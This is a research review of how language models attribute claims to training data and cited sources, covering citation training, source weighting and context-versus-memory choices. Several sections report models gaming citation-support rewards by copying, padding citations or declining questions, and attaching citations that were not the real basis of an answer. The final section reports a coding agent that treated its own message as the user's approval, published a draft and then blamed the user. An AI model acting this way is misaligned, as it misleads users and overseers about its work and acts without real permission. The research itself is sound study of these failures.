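Adding counts to the model's probabilities helped a little on two sets of questions. With a simple decision tree, accuracy at spotting wrong answers rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on one and from 71.2% to 72.8% on the other. On a third set it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but results there varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on the model's probability reached 64.2%. The combined version also used the probability the model gave to the question itself, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

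*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the two names in each sentence a model writes appear near each other in the training data. If the count is zero, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. When one model invented the name "Anna Żuławski" for a film director's mother, the count was zero and the search led to the right name, Małgorzata Braunek. On a set of questions that each required several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model got 32.7% right with this system, compared with 25.3% for the best rival, which used the model's internal signals to decide when to search.

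In a sample of wrong answers, this check caught about half of the false sentences. Most of the false sentences it missed linked two names that appear together in the data but have a different relationship. Searching for the relationship as well raised detection to 77–81%, but made the system search Wikipedia 39–51% more often. Since the sample contained only wrong answers, these figures don't show how often the check would flag a true sentence.

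Frequency in the training data can also be a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forget some facts that appear more than 1,000 times and learn some that appear ten times or fewer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) argues that a common association can make a model more likely to give a wrong answer, even when the evidence in the prompt favours another.

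Checking what the documents state might work better. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found a supporting passage in the top ten for 28.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for the right answers to their full set of questions. The real difference may be larger, because many of the "wrong" answers with support were acceptable, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. But the right answers included some the model hadn't given, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether support predicts accuracy.

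None of these experiments measured how reliable the supporting documents were or whether any were copied from others. A better test would count independent documents for and against each answer, weight them by reliability, and check whether this gave a better Brier score than the model's own confidence.

### Cost and access

Text matching needs few enough computing resources for everyday use. OLMoTrace runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of storage and no GPUs. The index that Min and colleagues used takes up about 28 terabytes and takes about 100 hours to build on 128 processors, but it can then be reused for any number of questions.

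Gradient methods need far more storage and computation. TrackStar's index takes up 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. Storing a gradient of the same size for each of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take about 750 terabytes, and a developer would have to recompute the gradients for each new model. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours of processing on high-end graphics chips, even though they sampled only 5.7 million documents.

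All these methods need the training data, which most leading developers keep private. Outsiders can sometimes use a public collection instead, because large web collections overlap. Min and colleagues used OLMo's data to decide when OpenAI's GPT-5 should search, and its accuracy on one set of questions was 59.7%, compared with 51.0% when it searched once before answering. But a match in OLMo's data can't show that GPT-5 trained on the same document. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes a similar limit on searching the web for sources after a model has answered, because the answer may draw on private data that no public search can find. A developer could trace answers through its private data and show users the results, but outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete.

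## Training models to cite retrieved documents

An assistant that searches before it answers can show its sources without anyone needing access to its training data, because the user can open the cited page. Developers can train models to cite better, usually by repeating five steps.

1. Software sends a question to a search engine or an index of documents.
2. It puts the most relevant passages, each with a number, in the model's context.
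3. The model writes an answer and gives passage numbers after its claims.
4. A checker, usually another language model, compares each claim with the passages cited for it and judges whether they support it.
5. The developer turns these judgements into a score. This can serve as a filter, so that only well-supported answers become training examples, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

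According to *CTRL-RAG* (2026), a common reward is a weighted sum of a score for giving the required citations and a score for including the right answer. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, is weighted 60% on citation quality and 40% on citation format. Its checker can rate a sentence "fully supported" if the source backs most of its information, so a sentence with one wrong date might still pass.

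### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences whose cited passages support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower has three sentences. "The tower opened in 1889" cites passages 1 and 2, which both give that date. "Gustave Eiffel's company built it" cites passage 3, which agrees, and passage 4, which is about hotels. "Painters recoat it about every seven years" has no citation. The cited passages support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one figure, F1:

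F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here it is 71%. A model could raise its recall by citing every passage after every sentence, but its precision would fall.

Both measures can reward unnecessary citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited several documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for its answer, "three months".

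### Quoting evidence and declining to answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind. GopherCite was a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that supported its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. The system sent the question to Google, wrote up to 64 candidate answers from the results and chose the one that a separate reward model scored highest. Software prevented the model from altering quotations. DeepMind trained the reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. The raters also judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true.

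When GopherCite answered every question, people judged 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. The researchers then had it say "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the threshold let it attempt 70% of the questions, the figures rose to over 90% and over 80%.

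For every 100 short questions, abstaining removed at least 13 bad answers and up to 17 good ones. The declined answers were much worse than average, so the score had some ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones. But the test was small, with 115 short questions and 121 longer ones.

GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, because a web page can support a false claim. The system also used whatever pages the search returned without checking whether they were reliable. It wrote its answer before choosing a quotation, so the quotation didn't have to be the reason for the answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to guarantee that the answer was based on the quotation.

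### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, tried to reward this kind of dependence directly. Their method removes the cited sentences from the context and measures how much less likely the model becomes to make the same statement. It also measures how likely the statement is when the model sees only the cited sentences. If r is the statement, E the cited sentences and C the whole context, the two measures combine into one reward:

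log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 when it sees only the cited sentences and 0.1 when it sees everything else. The reward is log 6, or about 1.8. If the model already knew the fact and gives it 0.6 both times, the reward is zero.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that another team had already trained to cite. They had it write ten alternative citations for each statement and trained it to prefer the one with the highest reward. This raised its average F1 on questions about long documents from 73.8 to 77.9. The score rose to 79.1 when the trained model again chose among ten citations.

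The winning citations tended to be longer, so the model could exploit the reward by learning to cite more text instead of better text. On one set of questions, precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9. The researchers fixed this by padding the losing citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the two.

Training improved the citations but hardly changed the correctness of the answers, which went from 69.6 to 69.8. This isn't surprising, because the two answers in each training pair contained the same statements and differed only in their citations.

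The F1 scores are based on whether GPT-4o judged that the cited text supported each statement, so they don't show that the answers had come to depend on the citations. Removing passages is also a weak test of dependence. *Cited but Unused* used similar measures to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. Measures based on removing passages scored 0.59 on average, and those based on keeping only some of them scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. As with training documents, removing one of several passages that state the same fact makes little difference.

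### How models exploit a reward for support

A reward for supported sentences can also make answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of their sentences that the retrieved passages supported, whether or not they cited them. The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one. If a share c of the sentences are copies, the reward is:

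c × (support rate of copied sentences) + (1 − c) × (support rate of the model's own sentences)

In one dataset, human reviewers found that the sources supported 98.1% of copied sentences and 87.8% of sentences the models had written themselves. At those rates, a model that increased its share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% would raise its reward from 91.9% to 96.0% without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own.

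The table shows Pham and colleagues' results from training Qwen3.5-9B this way. The last column is the share of known correct answers that appeared in the model's replies.

| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
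| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Every version scored better on support but included fewer correct answers. Penalising one shortcut led the model to another, such as declining to answer or writing empty sentences like "The song was released."

Pham and colleagues' solution gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence earns no credit for appearing in a good answer. In tests of four models on five datasets, this typically cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. But when two other language models compared whole answers, they rated the trained models'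 answers only about as highly as the untrained models' answers.

### Why a correct citation may not be faithful

A citation can be correct, meaning that the document supports the statement, but unfaithful, meaning that the answer did not depend on the document. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then attach a passage that says so. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The resulting answer looks the same as one the model took from the passage.

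A model that chooses an answer before searching for documents to support it may pass over documents that disagree, so its citations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. It also presents the cited documents as the basis for its answer when they were not, which makes it less honest even when the answer is right.

To find out how often this happens, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for this kind of task. They added each phrase to another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

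Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and checked what the model cited without the added words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in its context.

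This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better, and one did 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points. They also gave the agents fixed passages, but the agents had trained by running their own searches.

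These rates may overstate the problem. After the researchers added the words, the passage contained part of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages had some reason to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

*Cited but Unused* avoids that objection by replacing the model's answer with a false value throughout the passages. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 but cited passages in which the date had been changed to 1866. However, it may be reasonable for a model to reject such an implausible date. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 16.3% of the time when the false date was off by 120 to 200 years, but only 4.6% of the time when it was off by two to five years.

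A faithful citation can also support a false answer. Given passages altered in the same way, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967 and cited those passages. The larger Qwen2.5-14B was more useful in about a quarter of cases, giving the passage's value but warning that it looked wrong. The smaller models almost never did this.

Software can't yet reliably identify which answers came from the model's memory. The best signal in *Cited but Unused* compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, but it mostly measured whether the model already knew the answer. A model can know an answer and still use the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could supply 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. For every model tested, fewer than half of the citations the signal flagged as suspicious were flagged correctly.

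### Whether citing reduces hallucination

Pandya (March 2026) reported in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* that models hallucinated much less after training on conversations with citations. Pandya trained six models to reply in English and Hindi using numbered passages, first on translations, then on English conversations with citations, then on conversations in both languages. A final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the reward partly depended on correct citations, changed almost nothing.

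Mistral-7B's hallucination rate, as measured by software, rose from 0.078 to 0.120 after the translations, fell to 0.010 after the English conversations, and ended at 0.014. Citing may not explain the drop, because the smaller Llama-3.2-1B cited nothing in English, yet its hallucination rate in English fell from 0.810 to zero after the English conversations.

Pandya thinks the Llama model's hallucination rate was low because it had learned to avoid specific claims. If so, a low rate may only mean that a model says very little. But some of the model's replies were specific. When asked to confirm a restaurant booking, it gave the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, while the expected reply gave ENOALFAV. The software may therefore have missed some hallucinations, and no one checked its results by hand. Mistral's scores raise the same doubt, because a separate automatic measure of its factual consistency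 in English fell from 0.124 to 0.073 over the course of training.

Mistral's citations also stopped depending on their sources. Before training, 76.7% of them disappeared when Pandya removed the passage they cited, but after training none did. The model had apparently learned to put citations where they usually go. For Flan-T5-Base, a much smaller model with a different design, the share that disappeared rose from 64.7% to 88.9%.

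Citing may still have helped some of the models. To find out, Pandya would need to train a model on the same conversations without the citations. The team that built Chuang and colleagues' starting model made a similar comparison, training on the same questions and answers with and without citations. The model trained with citations scored 69.6 for correctness, and the one trained without them scored 67.6. More than half of that gap came from one of the five tests, which involved summarising government reports, and the two scores came from separate evaluations. Citing therefore seems to improve the answers only slightly, if at all.

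### Sources in deployed assistants

Commercial assistants have better search tools than the models in most of these experiments. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a later test without answer options, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average.

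The six assistants averaged about 88% accuracy. More than 70% of their mistakes happened because they found the wrong source or failed to find a relevant one, so at least one answer in twelve was wrong for this reason. When they found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer.

The rate of bad citations could be much higher, because even a correct answer can cite a page that doesn't support it. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues found that sources did not adequately support 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers.

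A real and relevant page can still be the wrong source. The assistants' accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the BBC's Hindi report.

Having sources to cite also did little to protect the assistants from misleading questions. When the researchers added a small false detail to a question, models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions fell to 19–70%. The worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

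It is still unclear whether citations help people notice such mistakes. Software scored the assistants' answers, so the audit can't show what a reader would have caught. None of the experiments above compared readers who had citations with readers who didn't. In a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, about a third of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it difficult to tell what was true.

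A citation can only help a reader who opens it. A reader who looked up the Seljuk Empire in the altered passages would have seen the wrong date, but one who opened the Batman plot summary would have found Heath Ledger's name and might have been satisfied. Readers also may not prefer well-sourced answers. Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to raters.

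## How models weigh sources named in the prompt

In the largest test so far, models changed their answers about as much for a claim from an unreliable news site as for one from a reliable site. This should be the easiest case for source memory, because the prompt names the source and the model only has to use it.

### Reliable and unreliable outlets

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, each with the following steps.

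1. The model answers a question with a numerical answer, such as how many pupils Angola had per teacher in 1984.
2. The researchers multiply the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three. If the true ratio were 30, this would give 10, 15, 30, 60 or 90.
3. They tell the model that a named news outlet said the answer is this figure, and ask what it thinks now.
4. They record how far the answer moved.

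The researchers used 132 real outlets, with reliability scores that combined several existing sets of ratings. Source discernment means changing one's belief more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. They measured it with a Spearman correlation, which shows how closely the ranking of trials by belief change matches their ranking by outlet reliability. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

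The table shows five of the models. The second column of numbers gives the share of trial pairs in which the more reliable outlet moved the answer further, with ties counting as half. Both trials in a pair used the same question and the same true or false figure. Truth discernment is the correlation between how much the model changed its answer and how much closer the outlet's figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column covers cases where the model was right and the outlet was wrong.

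| Model | Source discernment | Reliable outlet had more effect | Truth discernment | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | 51% | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. A perfect score would be undesirable, because a model that knows Angola's ratio shouldn't change its answer for any outlet. The correlation also mixes questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which could hide a real effect. Comparisons within a single question avoid that problem, but their results were barely better than chance. The answer didn't change in about 48% of trials, and these ties pull the results towards 50%, but not enough to explain why they are this close to it.

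The size of the change correlated weakly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). The researchers had chosen equal numbers of reliable and unreliable outlets at each of three levels of popularity, so popularity did not predict reliability in this experiment. They suspect that models learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

Newer models got better at recognising good claims but not good sources. GPT-5 had the highest truth discernment of any model tested, but lower source discernment than GPT-4o. Larger models had slightly higher source discernment than smaller ones in two of four matched pairs, such as 0.06 for GPT-4o against 0.03 for GPT-4o mini, and no higher in the other two. The newest models tested date from 2025 and several are much older, so the exact scores may not apply to current products. Still, source discernment did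 not improve steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so there is little reason to expect progress in other abilities to fix it.

A model might reasonably ignore the outlet, since it has only the user's word that the outlet gave that figure. To test this possibility, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified what the outlet said, or showed them the claim as a search result. Neither change made a detectable difference.

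### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model could fail this test because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To distinguish these causes, the researchers had models rate the outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to change their answer a lot for a highly reliable source and only a little for an unreliable one.

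The models' average ratings of the outlets correlated at 0.41 with the real scores, so the models had some idea which outlets were reliable. The size of the change correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so they partly followed their own judgement. With both weaknesses combined, source discernment reached only 0.089, which is more than double the usual figure but still very low for a model explicitly told to weigh the source.

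If the ratings were the only link between reliability and the answers, we would expect source discernment to be closer to 0.19, the product of 0.41 and 0.46. The shortfall may be because the models rated each outlet after seeing its claim. A model that found a figure implausible could have rated the outlet low as a result, so its changes would match its ratings even if it knew nothing about the outlet. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would be a better test.

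Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating and also told models to weigh the source's reliability. This prompt improved source discernment, but models changed their answers too much and gave up more of their correct ones.

### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

Models clearly prefer some broad kinds of source to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. The tables were attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Because the people and sources were invented, the models had only the type of source to guide their choice.

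The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. If a model gives table A a 55% chance without sources and 70% when the prompt credits A to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test. An individual's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

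These results are compatible with near-zero source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets only with one another, so a model that favors newspapers over strangers could still fail their test. Their models also had to revise an earlier answer, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models only had to choose between two claims about which they had no prior knowledge.

The ranking may not be a good one. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be wrong or captured by outside interests, and that no single ranking suits every subject. A model should presumably trust a resident over a national newspaper about whether a building's lift works. Most models also usually picked one of the two tables even when they could choose "Can't be answered", though they had too little information to tell which table was right.

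A model's stated preference between sources can also differ from its behaviour. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. In most of the others, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger.

### Repetition outweighs the source

Repeating a claim once was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways.

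| What supported the social media claim | Average shift away from the government's claim |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

The models' answers depended much more on how many times the text appeared than on how many users supported it. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, but it shifted the answers almost as much as a copy from a second user. Naming two users above one table shifted them much less, though it provides as much support as two users with a table each. This resembles the illusory truth effect in people, but the cause may be different because both copies were in the prompt together.

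A prompt warning models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. So the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to ignore it. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. The student sometimes saw one of the tables twice, while the teacher always saw each table once. The training minimised:

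0.2 × (difference from the teacher when neither table repeats) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher when one table repeats)

The researchers trained the student model with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78–79%. The model's preference for a government source over no source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of its original size.

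The same training might not work on larger models or on ordinary documents, where repeated claims rarely appear as identical tables. It also teaches a model only to disregard copies, without rewarding it for telling them from independent reports.

### Contradictions make sources easier to use

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that most models repeated facts from fan fiction when no better document was available. They also tested models on two other tasks. In one, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the other, the model had to write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document that contained different information. The table shows how often models used fan fiction or otherwise failed. In the last two columns, the reliable source is Encyclopedia Britannica.

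| Model | Only fan fiction had the answer | Britannica contradicted it | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last three models reason before they answer. Reasoning helped a great deal when the documents disagreed, perhaps because the models had to choose between them and the source was an obvious basis for choosing. When the documents didn't disagree, o3 and o4-mini repeated the fan fiction almost as often as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at summaries, included material from Reddit in more than half of its summaries.

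A model can flag a source as doubtful in its reasoning and still repeat the source's claims in its answer. In one example, Gemini's reasoning included a note that a document was fan fiction and should be treated with caution unless another source confirmed it. Its draft still mentioned grants for local projects, which only the story had described, and its final summary named the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

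Models may have relied on writing style as well as the labels, because a language model wrote each document in the style of its supposed source. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate was 20.3% on the generated documents and 28.8% on the real articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but mostly because it declined to answer. When the researchers asked why, its typical answer was that the sources disagreed and that Reuters was more trustworthy, which was the information it needed to choose an answer.

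### Facts and hearsay

A prompt can also show how a claim reached the model without naming anyone. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene, asked how likely a statement about it was, and then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. The added sentence began with "Here is something else you learned" half the time and "Someone said that" the other half.

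Hearsay moved the models' estimates less than a stated fact did in 13 of 15 setups, by between 2.0 and 8.9 percentage points. The estimates of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol moved an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction for a stated fact and 5.4 points less for hearsay. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates moved 22.0 points for a fact and 3.1 points less for hearsay. These models are much more recent than the ones Ashkinaze and colleagues used, and they clearly respond to the wording.

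Jhang had no human answers to compare with the models' answers and makes no claim about how large the discount should be. Suppose a model assigns probability q to the speaker's statement being true, and a false statement would leave its estimate unchanged. Its estimate should then move q times as far as it would for an established fact. GPT-6.1 Sol's movement fell to 79% of the original and Claude's to 86%, which correspond to q values of 0.79 and 0.86. Those values seem reasonable for an anonymous speaker making small talk about a festival.

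Hearsay also made more estimates move the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so discounting isn't the whole explanation. A doubtful report of a water festival might lower the chance of rain only slightly, but it shouldn't raise it.

Turkish has different verb endings for first-hand and second-hand information, which lets researchers compare how models and people treat sources. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." or the same sentence with "the lady next door" as the source. Both sources are second-hand and differ only in trustworthiness. Among completions with one of the two endings, people used *-di*, the more committed one, 67.7% of the time for trustworthy sources and 51.8%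 for doubtful ones.

Ten language models showed no such consistent pattern. Google's Gemma-3-27B came closest. When asked for a past-tense word, it used *-di* 97.9% of the time for trustworthy sources and 84.5% for doubtful ones. Orbita shifted the wrong way with one prompt and the right way with another, though the second result could easily be chance. Most of the models were small, and some rarely produced a usable word, so the comparison reveals little about the leading models. Unlike the numerical experiments, it does test whether a model's wording shows listeners how strongly it endorses a second-hand claim.

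### Choosing between context and parametric knowledge

When a claim in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model should favour one or the other based on its confidence in its own answer and the reliability of the source. For example, a user's report of yesterday's election result should override older training data, but a web page that says the capital of Poland is in England should not.

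Whether a model uses the prompt or its own memory also depends on factors other than the named source, including the model's size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", with no source, followed by a question about the same fact. On average, the models gave the capital they remembered only 30% of the time. Larger models used their own knowledge more often, partly because small ones had less of it. When asked about the test's books, the smaller models couldn't name a single author even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to give.

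Rewording the question while keeping the same false statement changed one model's use of memory by up to 95 percentage points. For Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells before the question raised its acceptance of the false capital from 29% to 93%. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made the standard chat versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 models rely more on memory, by 20.9 points on average, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models rely on it less, by 12.7 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no stable tendency to favour context or memory. A developer who measured trust in a source with a single prompt could therefore get a very misleading result.

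*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* looks inside models to find out how a claim's apparent authority affects this choice. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B either that "the grass is definitely purple" or that this was an unverified rumour, then asked what colour the grass was. The model followed such claims 90% of the time when they were stated as definite and 14% of the time when they were presented as rumours.

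To find where the model represented this difference, they used prompts whose claims were true, so that context and memory agreed. They averaged the model's activations for the confident versions and for the rumours, and took the difference between the averages as an "authority" direction, s. The position of any activation h along that direction is a single number, z. They then took a matching pair of false claims, one confident and one a rumour, and gave each the other's value:

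new h = h + (z from the other prompt − z) s

This changes only the authority value in the activation. Exchanging the values at eight layers narrowed the gap between confident claims and rumours by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore use these values when they choose between context and memory.

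The values explain only part of the choice, though. If nothing else mattered, exchanging them would have completely reversed the gap, and models would have believed the rumours and doubted the confident claims. On average, exchanging them produced between 15% and 34% of that shift.

The direction was also partly specific to the task. A direction learned from colour prompts closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for one learned from those materials questions. Yet inserting authority values from the colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68% of the gap. Models may therefore represent authority in a similar way across subjects but connect it to their answers differently in each. In a further test with facts about countries and US states, a probe could identify the claim's authority almost perfectly, but changing the value at any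 one layer hardly affected the answer.

Most of these prompts varied how the claim was worded rather than who made it. In Qwen, directions learned from one type of cue (wording, named sources, cited evidence or claims of consensus) largely worked for the others, so the model seems to process them as similar signals. That would make it easier to mislead, since adding "definitely" to a claim is much easier than earning a good reputation.

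### When the label replaces the evidence

A model can also rely on a source label when it should be reading the evidence. For example, models trained on answer options with reward labels later chose wrong answers by following those labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) looks for a similar problem in fact-checking, where software may mark each piece of evidence as coming from a high-trust or low-trust source.

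Their models read a claim and the evidence, then gave a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence score and a decision about whether to search for more evidence. The researchers swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence or the names of the sources. They argue that this should affect the confidence score and the decision to search, but not the verdict.

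Confidence and searching almost always moved in the intended direction, but the verdict sometimes changed too. Among cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange, the verdict changed in 4–23% for Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. One claim was that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of John Lewis, the civil rights leader. Raising the label on a Facebook post from low to high switched the verdict from supported to refuted, with 95% confidence both times.

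In that example, "refuted" was the right answer. The post said that the church's pastor had referred to social distancing, so trusting the post more was a reason to reject the claim. The model's clearer mistake was its earlier 95% confidence in the opposite verdict. Most of the other changes were to or from "not enough information", a verdict that can be reasonable when the model learns that all the evidence comes from poor sources.

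This also affects how to read the finding that reinforcement learning made the larger Qwen3 model worse. In the main test, training raised its rate of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. But switches between "supported" and "refuted", which are the hardest to defend, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase came from changes involving "not enough information". The reward did not explicitly include reliability, but every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could learn to judge those claims correctly from the source alone.

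Prompting models to base the verdict on the evidence backfired, mainly because the same prompt advised them not to commit when all the evidence was low-trust. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced verdict changes by 7–35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. It did not reduce outright reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

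Su and colleagues train the model on the assumption that its verdict should never depend on a label, which is questionable when the evidence conflicts. If a reliable source supports a claim and an unreliable one denies it, swapping their labels should change which one the model believes. They reply that labels can be outdated or tampered with, and that a model can already express doubt through its confidence and by searching. Their rule suits a system whose labels an attacker could alter, but where the labels are accurate, it would teach a model to ignore the best available reason for preferring one document to another.

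## Keeping track of who said what in conversations and stored notes

Models can also lose track of who said what in their own conversations. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five bad typos, wrote a message saying the typos were intentional and the agent should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent replied, "no that was your message!"

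This is a failure of reality monitoring, and it can lead a model to treat its own guess as an instruction. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar cases from other users. In one, Claude asked whether to commit its progress on a project, then treated its own question as the user's approval.

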